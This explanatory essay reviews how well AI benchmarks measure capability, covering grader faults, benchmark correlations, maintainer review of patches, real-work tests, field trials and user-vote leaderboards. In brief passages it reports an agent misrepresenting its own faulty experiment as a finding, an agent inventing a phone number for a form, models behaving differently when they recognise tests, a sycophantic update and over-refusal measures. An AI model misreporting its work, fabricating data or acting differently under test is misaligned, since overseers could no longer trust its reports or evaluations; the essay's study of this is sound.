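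A single fault in a grader can distort a comparison even if every task is sound. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compared two agent designs on an airline customer-service benchmark. The general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than the specialised one. But the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished without triggering it. As a result, only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations, the two agents tied.

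Much of that improvement came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the general agent's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The correction was right under the benchmark's rules, but those rules let an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing.

### Whether revised tests predict better

These comparisons show which scores changed, but not whether the new scores better predict performance elsewhere. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for four commonsense reasoning benchmarks and a revised version of each.

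| Original | What it asks | Revised version | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous reference means | WinoWhat | Paraphrased questions |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday situation continues | GoldenSwag | About 1,500 of 10,000 questions kept |
| Social IQA | Why people act and how they react | Filtered Social IQA | About 1,300 of 2,000 questions kept |
| Physical IQA | How objects work | Physical IQA-RUP | Paraphrased questions |

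Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 models from six families on all eight versions and on eight other tasks that also require common sense, which they call downstream tasks. In False Beliefs, for example, a model has to work out what a character wrongly believes, and in TRIP it has to judge whether a series of physical events makes sense. The other tasks cover emotions, sarcasm, implied meanings, presuppositions, indirect requests and the timing of events in a conversation. Gevers and Daelemans define a benchmark's criterion validity as how well it predicts performance on these downstream tasks.

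Three of the four revisions largely kept the original ranking of the models, and none reliably improved prediction. WinoWhat, the paraphrased version of WinoGrande, changed the ranking more but predicted worse. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.883, while WinoWhat's was 0.351. The paraphrases evidently changed what the test measured or added noise. This was the clearest difference among 32 benchmark-task pairs, so it probably overstates the typical harm from paraphrasing.

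Neither the original benchmarks nor their revisions were much use for choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a downstream task by about six positions on average, compared with the 7.7 expected for 23 models if the two rankings were unrelated. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a downstream task typically shared only about one model.

The correlations could also reflect general ability, since a larger or better model may do well on everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore added three control tests of grammar, difficult science questions, and maths and logic. After they adjusted for these scores and for each model's size and family, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a downstream task remained statistically significant.

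In a more practical test, they fitted a prediction to five model families and applied it to the sixth, repeating this until every family had been left out once. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. Predictions based only on model size and the control tests had an R² of −0.28 for False Beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised these to as much as 0.48 and 0.45. The commonsense scores therefore contained some useful information, but the revised versions had no consistent advantage over the originals, and using both rarely helped. Gains on other tasks were smaller or depended on how the researchers scored the answers, and predictions for emotions and sarcasm remained worse than guessing the average score.

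### How much the study can show

Several of the downstream tasks are very small. The emotions task has 31 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score nine points too high or too low by chance. If the models' true accuracies also varied by about nine points, half of the variation in scores would be noise. Even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would then be expected to correlate with the scores at only about √0.5, or 0.71. A revision could therefore improve prediction without the improvement showing up in the study's results.

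But noise doesn't explain all the weak results. The presupposition task has about 201 questions, and no benchmark had a significant positive correlation with it. Some correlations with the implied-meaning task were significantly negative, and random noise pulls correlations towards zero but wouldn't regularly reverse them.

The study also included only 23 models, so it could easily have missed a revision that raised a correlation from 0.5 to 0.6. Its failure to find a reliable improvement therefore does not show that the revisions were useless.

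The models were all open, released between 2022 and 2024, and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than today's best. As with SWE-bench Verified, faults may account for a larger share of errors when models are strong, so repair could matter more for them. The two oldest families, unlike the other four, had also not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the differences between models may come from their training rather than their ability in common-sense reasoning.

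Gevers and Daelemans calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer option and counted the most probable option as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. This method gives the same result every time and avoids disputes about how to grade free text, but the most probable option can differ from the answer the model would write for a user. The method is unlikely to explain the weak correlations, because using it for both the benchmarks and the downstream tasks should, if anything, make their results agree more.

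The most serious limitation is that the downstream tasks are also benchmarks, with short questions and answer keys. Gevers and Daelemans had to remove ambiguous or unnatural examples from several of them. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the study is closer to a test of convergent validity, or agreement between tests of related abilities. It doesn't show whether a model with a higher score on GoldenSwag gives customers better advice.

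### When repair can improve prediction

The finding is still plausible, because correlations don't depend on the level of scores. If a repair adds five points to every score, or raises each by a quarter, the scores' correlation with any outcome stays the same. A repair can therefore make a benchmark much fairer without making it predict outcomes any better.

Accurate scores matter, even when the ranking of models is already correct, if people compare a score with a fixed standard. OpenAI uses evaluation results in safety decisions about its models, and warns that faulty tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. If unfair tests hide half of a model's ability to do something dangerous, people may underestimate the danger, even though the tests hide half of every other model's ability too.

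A revised benchmark could also predict outcomes better even if the ranking barely changes. Suppose Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a correlation of 0.5 with some outcome, such as how much of the agents' work users keep. Given the rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, version 2.1's correlation with that outcome could mathematically be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.73. The rank correlation therefore can't be used to determine which version is right where they differ.

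Repair is most likely to improve prediction when faults affect systems unequally, as with the airline agent that the grader often ignored. It can also help when faults add random noise, such as when a correct solution sometimes runs out of memory and crashes. Repair matters more near the top of a leaderboard, where a few faulty tasks can outweigh the real differences between systems.

A repair can also make a benchmark worse at predicting performance outside the test by removing something that matters there. For instance, the repairs to SWE-Bench Pro meant that agents no longer had to work out what they were being asked to do.

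A few benchmark makers compare their scores with outcomes. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict what happens when a company makes a change, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking at forecasting the results of real changes. The correlation was 0.92, although the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92. The benchmark ranked the better forecaster higher in 89% of pairs of models. Running this comparison on a faulty benchmark and on its repaired version would show directly whether the repairs made its scores better predictors of outcomes.

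## Studies of how benchmark scores correlate

Few benchmark makers have outcome data like RehearsalBench's, but many have scores for the same models on dozens of other benchmarks. Researchers can use these scores to check whether a new benchmark measures anything the existing ones don't.

### What a general factor is

In this invented example, five models take two maths tests and two history tests.

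| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Ancient history | Modern history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 45 | 35 | 37 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 46 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 56 | 56 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| D | 66 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 70 |
| E | 85 | 83 | 77 | 75 | 80 |

The two maths tests correlate at 0.98, and so do the two history tests, which is good evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires maths scores to correlate less with history scores. They do, but the correlation is still 0.88 or 0.89, so someone who saw only the algebra and ancient history scores might think both tests measured the same ability.

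All the correlations are high because some models are better at everything. A general factor is a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common. Here it accounts for 94% of the variation in scores when each test has equal weight. Most of the other 6% is the difference between maths and history, which could still matter to a user. Model C does 8 points better at history, while model E does 8 points better at maths.

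In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. For 19 language models on five benchmarks, the figure was 90%.

A general factor summarises the correlations between test scores but doesn't explain them. The tests might all depend on one ability, or each might draw on several skills, with different tests sharing some of the same skills. Language models also learn from much the same text, and developers design each new model to beat the last. If a sample includes old and new models, maths and history scores will correlate strongly even if the two skills have nothing in common, because developers improved both over the same years.

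### Labels that don't separate abilities

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them about capabilities and 39 about safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal", and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They left out four saturated benchmarks and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format.

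Apart from summarisation tests, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly on average as those with the same label, with a difference of 0.00. Someone who knows how models rank on one reasoning test would therefore learn about as much from a knowledge test as from a second reasoning test. Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities, because the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters and the stronger ones were probably better at both.

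The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. Many correlations among the refusal, bias and safety-detection tests were close to zero or negative. The gap was wider for models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than for earlier ones (0.21), so old, weak models don't explain the gap.

Weak agreement may mean that some of these tests are bad, but it may also mean that the label covers several things. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, an assessment of newborn babies that combines five signs that need not correlate. A model could likewise avoid racial stereotypes in stories and still treat job applicants unequally. In that case, a team needs to test for both and should not average the scores without a reason for the weights.

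Among safety tests, refusal tests check that a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check that it answers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Scores on the two groups correlated at −0.42, meaning that models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. A single trait, general caution, could explain this negative correlation. Over-refusal tests are still useful, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the refusal tests.

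### Answer format and the case of BBQ

Scores on two tests can agree because both tests use the same method to elicit answers. Campbell and Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring each trait with several methods. A similar check is possible for bias benchmarks because several of them cover both gender and race. If these benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, a model's gender scores should agree across benchmarks. But Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups agreed far more closely than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations.

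They also tested whether shared labels or shared formats better predicted agreement among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. They divided the formats into multiple choice, short answers that must match a reference, and free answers that another model grades. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided the formats only by whether a model graded the answers, sharing a format had an effect of 0.526 and sharing a label no longer helped predict agreement.

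The second result is less persuasive than it looks. Nine of the ten refusal tests used a model as grader and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate. The tenth refusal test, which was multiple choice, is better evidence because its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark.

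A score on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, can depend on an ability the test isn't meant to measure. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. If the next version of a model answers correctly, it may have become less biased or merely better at noticing missing information.

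BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with an average absolute correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be partly because bias tests agree so little with one another that BBQ had no consistent ranking to match. Not every safety test follows this pattern. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any kind of capability test.

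BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either company could raise its model's accuracy on BBQ by improving the model's reasoning, without making the model any fairer.

### Separating size from ability

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks without first removing the effect of general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate general ability from model size. The study used 4,395 openly available models and 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

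The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters and compared how far the models beat or missed those predictions. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do so on others. Better training data or methods could explain this.

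In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns argues that the factor is mainly a stand-in for size. In a new analysis that included size, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

But the new analysis also changed the scale of the scores. Guessing on two-option questions gives 50%, so Kearns stretched the scale near that floor and near 100%. On the new scale, a rise from 55% to 60% counts twice as much as a rise from 75% to 80%. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, which shows that the dominant factor had broken up because of the rescaling rather than the adjustment for size.

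Kearns also tested whether the new factors helped predict performance on a task left out of the analysis. They predicted better than an older method on 12 of the 19 tasks and had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study shows convincingly that model size affects scores on many tasks at once, but it doesn't establish which separate abilities remain after accounting for size.

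Other work on the same leaderboard suggests that scores depend partly on something common to all the benchmarks and partly on something specific to each one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models. With one general factor, predictions of held-out answers scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. A benchmark's own factor could reflect a distinct ability or a quirk of the benchmark's format. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

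### Twelve benchmarks and one dominant factor

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether newer benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something that academic tests miss. It uses July 2026 scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, covering 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, where a configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Zhu counts four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, which consists of professional tasks; Terminal-Bench 2.1; and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

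Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. Removing the trend over time from each benchmark reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from −5 to 33 percentage points.

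Removing the trend also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly through better training. The adjusted scores are still useful to a buyer choosing among models released in the same month, since a benchmark that mainly separates this year's models from last year's shows little about how those models differ.

Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Under a rule fixed in advance, a factor counted only if it accounted for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this threshold, both before and after the adjustment for date. In the three-factor version, the economic benchmarks grouped with a hard coding test and a knowledge test that penalises invented answers, so "economic" may be the wrong name for that group even if it is real.

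In the last test, Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance for the four benchmarks together, and it was clear for three of them individually.

A second ability can be too minor to count as a factor in a small sample and still improve predictions a little, so Zhu could find evidence for only one factor even though three factors predicted better. In the invented table, one number per model accounts for 94% of the variation, and the difference between maths and history is far too small to pass Zhu's rule. But that difference still helps in predicting algebra scores. Model E scored 85 in algebra and averaged 78 on the other three tests, so a guess that gives geometry more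 weight than history will be closer than the average. The same is true for model C, which scored 56 in algebra and averaged 61 on the others.

The gain also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Two other methods used decision trees, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. With these, the single average predicted all four economic benchmarks better, and by a wider margin. The linear result deserves more trust, because tree methods usually need more data than 96 configurations and were less accurate here than the linear methods even with a single input. But Zhu did not choose the method in advance, which weakens the evidence.

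The gain also doesn't show that economic benchmarks contain information that academic ones lack. Using three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by at least as much on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, as did a second version of Terminal-Bench. Hiding all four at once would have better tested whether academic scores are enough to predict economic ones.

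### When a new test agrees with the old ones

New benchmarks added to a collection may measure the same thing as the existing ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark with six domains, one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), a test of word inflection and a test of word definitions correlate at 0.98, so dropping either one would barely change the ranking of a similar range of models.

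A new test whose scores correlate with an old one's can still be useful. It may replace a test that is saturated or has faulty tasks, and it may separate two similar models even though both tests rank weak models below strong ones. A near copy with secret questions, like those in SWE-Bench Pro, can also help detect contamination.

### When a new test disagrees

A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the task might require a separate skill or its grading might be faulty. Summarisation had the weakest correlations with other tasks in the Estonian benchmark, and it was also the exception among the capability tests of Desai and colleagues. Both projects graded summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score badly. The Estonian benchmark's developers suspect ROUGE is the cause. They could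 test this by having people rank the summaries without seeing the ROUGE scores. If the rankings agreed with ROUGE, that would support the idea that summarising is a separate skill, but if they agreed with the other tests instead, ROUGE would be at fault.

Reading models' answers sometimes shows why a benchmark disagrees with others. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks over answer formats, including bAbI, a set of short puzzles. The instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as the two directions for walking from an office to a garden. On those 52 questions, 47 of the 53 models scored zero. Any disagreement with other reasoning tests on these questions would have come from the instructions.

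Random noise also lowers correlations. Suppose two tests measure abilities that correlate at 0.9. If only half of the variation in the new test's scores reflects real differences between models, compared with 90% for the old test, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.6. The new test would seem to measure a fairly distinct ability, mostly because its scores are unreliable. A team can check for this by giving the same models a second set of questions of the same kind. If scores on the two sets barely correlate, a low correlation with older tests is weak evidence that the new test measures something different.

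Even a reliable test with a sound grader may measure something that nobody needs. The most useful evidence of a test's value is whether its scores improve predictions of an outcome outside the tests, such as the share of a model's work that customers accept. In an invented example, a team's old test has a correlation of 0.6 with that outcome, so it explains 36% of the variation. The team is considering three new tests.

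| New test | Correlation with old test | Correlation with outcome | Variation explained by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0.9 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Distinct and useful | 0.3 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Distinct but no help | 0.3 | 0.18 | 36% |

The last two tests have the same correlation with the old one, so no study of benchmark scores alone could tell them apart. The third might still predict some other outcome, and the team should decide which outcome matters before looking at the results. Otherwise it could try many outcomes and keep one that the test predicts only by chance.

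The outcome should also be more than another benchmark. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) suggests checking whether scores on olympiad maths problems predict other signs of reasoning, such as results on commonsense benchmarks. This is reasonable, but as Desai and colleagues point out, few if any benchmarks have themselves been validated, and two tests could agree because they share a fault.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) comes closer to an outside check by comparing benchmark scores with rankings from people who judged the models' answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with the human rankings at more than 0.80, while average scores on English benchmarks had no statistically significant correlation. The Basque tests therefore add information that the English ones lack for a developer who serves Basque speakers.

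Experiments can provide another kind of evidence, because they change a model instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. If a developer trains a model on one skill and only the new test's score rises, the new test probably measures something that the old tests don't. What it measures may still be narrow, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on dilemmas like those in its own test.

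## Other ways to assess capability, and how benchmarks compare

Benchmarks are cheap to run because a program or another model can grade thousands of answers. With more money or time, researchers can ask experts to review a model's work, watch an agent carry out a real project, measure whether people work faster with AI, collect users' votes, or have models predict future events. These methods can provide evidence from outside benchmarks, which comparing benchmarks with each other can't. They also have errors, some larger than those in a well-maintained benchmark.

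### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified accepts a patch if it passes the project's tests. In real projects, a patch must also satisfy a maintainer (one of the programmers responsible for the code), who reads each pull request (PR) before merging it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

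METR hired four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. For each one, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and they gave the main reason for any rejection.

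The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23% of tasks, or 33% after adjustment.

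The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. But even at those extremes, the average gap would be 16 or 30 points, so the main finding still holds.

Some of the rejected patches passed every test but didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code. Better tests could catch more of these. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Repairing the tests wouldn't help with those, because tests only check how code behaves when it runs.

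These faults were more common in some models than others. METR converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
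| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when the tests do the scoring but ties for last when the maintainers do, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. The exact minutes are not very reliable, because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate.

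The models also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit, which found material faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR's three projects don't include Django, the source of nearly half the benchmark's tasks. A benchmark can easily be both too strict about unstated details and too lenient about quality.

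### Grading AI by the standards of a real job

Some benchmarks already imitate paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job.

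Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggested picking tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and testing again as models improve. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with tasks from his own work, and the AI failed all of them.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The model has to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Reviewers grade its work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and the score is the share it meets. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

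In October 2026 the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. This work could have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report.

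By November both companies had released new versions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. None of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

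Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives earlier index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174. Both companies' models therefore gained roughly eight to ten points on the index, but if the tasks and grading stayed the same, only Anthropic's improved at Epoch's own work.

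Epoch also revises its task set, dropping tasks as models master them, so someone who follows its average score over the years could miss real progress. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If a model averages 65% on the five remaining kinds of task and would have scored 100% on the chart task, including that task would raise its average to about 71%.

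The standards are also Epoch's alone, and a reader who doesn't care about its taste in graphics might rank the models differently. But replacing the human reviewers with models would not be a safe way to widen the sample, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### A few long tasks, watched closely

Grading finished work can miss how a model produced it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in the real world. People may step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability under test. Researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

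They argue that benchmark scores may be too high, because developers can train a model on any task precise enough to grade automatically, or too low, because an agent fails when it meets a CAPTCHA or a website's rate limit. Top models also score near the maximum on many benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure.

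As a first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that let it use a browser and work for days. The researchers wanted to see whether, besides writing the app, the agent could do the harder work of obtaining certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and following the app through review.

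They first did two dry runs to find faults in their setup. In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The other time, the agent had lost track of login details it already had, and it recovered after asking for help.

The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and submission. The agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut its costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

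The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it by how often it needed avoidable help, and they think this may have discouraged it from asking. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its screenshot in the store has formatting errors. An automated grader that checked only whether Apple had accepted the app would have recorded a success with no faults. Once researchers know about such a fault, they can turn it into a benchmark task, for example by giving an agent a form that requires information it doesn't have.

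One success proves that an agent can do the task, but is little evidence of how often it will, since even an agent with a 5% success rate would succeed in one run in 20. Running the trial 300 times would measure the rate, but would cost about $300,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method can't rank models, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than runs by different agents. They recommend it for early warning, and they notified Apple four weeks before publishing because people may soon use agents to flood the App Store with apps.

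The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Trials with people at work

An agent that can finish a task alone may still be a poor assistant, and a weaker one may save its user hours of work. A field trial directly measures how much an agent helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

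*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

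According to METR's maintainer study, the best models at the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The researchers think the gap between passing tests and passing review makes the slowdown a little less surprising. A programmer who gets code that works but doesn't fit the project has to spend time reading and fixing it, or throw it away, and even a repaired benchmark doesn't measure that time.

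The result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

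Better tools probably explain much of the change, but METR considers the new figures unreliable and suspects the true saving is larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others joined but withheld tasks they weren't willing to do without AI, and lower pay than in the first trial may have made this worse. Tasks had also become harder to time because a programmer could have several agents working at once.

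Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If the programmer submits all 50 tasks where AI doesn't help but only 10 of those where it does, the trial will measure a saving of about 8%, even with perfect randomisation and timing. This bias grows as the technology improves, because fewer people will agree to do without a more useful tool.

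Benchmarks don't have that problem, because they test a model on every task. But a field trial uses new work that nobody has solved yet, so contamination is hardly a concern. Also, no benchmark would have revealed that programmers overestimated their own speed by about 40 points.

### Votes from users

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions and vote between two unnamed models. This is quicker and far larger than a field trial, but it depends on users' impressions. The site converts the votes into ratings, much like chess ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the votes, leaving out ties, is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). With a 100-point lead, A's expected share is 64%. With a 10-point lead it is 51.4%, a difference that few users would notice.

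Visitors who vote on AI answers ask their own questions, which is an advantage over a fixed test. However, most vote after a short exchange and cannot easily check a difficult answer. Their votes are therefore a more direct measure of what people like than of what is correct or useful. OpenAI's sycophantic 2025 update also pleased users in a small trial.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 openly available models together had received about 30%. Developers can train on the questions in this data. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a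 related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The site's operators replied that any developer may test private versions, and that the leaderboard shows the score of the model a company releases, not the best score it got in testing. They also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would raise a score based on human votes.

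The reply answers part of the criticism. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and chance moves each rating by about 10 points. The highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. If the site then rates the released model using only fresh votes, the new rating won't include that luck. But if the versions really differ, the company has picked the one voters like best, and it will still rate highly on fresh votes. Its rating is then a fair measure of what voters like, but a poorer guide to anything else, such as accuracy, if the company gained votes through a friendlier tone or more attractive formatting.

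Votes have no answer key, so this problem can't be solved by repairing one. The operators can adjust ratings for features such as length and formatting and limit private testing, but they can't stop developers from learning what voters like.

### Questions whose answers don't exist yet

Forecasting contests avoid leaked answers altogether, because a model can't have memorised the result of, for example, an election that hasn't taken place. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

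Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead in points is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave that outcome 61% and the bots gave it 50%, the professionals lead by about 20 points.

That was about their average lead in spring 2025. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the lead was 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, which is like forecasting 50.13% instead of 50%. This is a statistical tie, so the contest no longer shows which team is better. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before.

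When a test uses new questions each season, a bot's score might rise because the bot has improved or because the season was easy to predict. Giving both teams the same questions solves this problem, because an easy season helps the professionals too. But organisers have to wait months for results, a badly worded question can be as hard to score as a defective benchmark task, and bots can search for other people's forecasts. The result is also weak evidence of ability at other work, since a good forecaster may be unable to fix a program.

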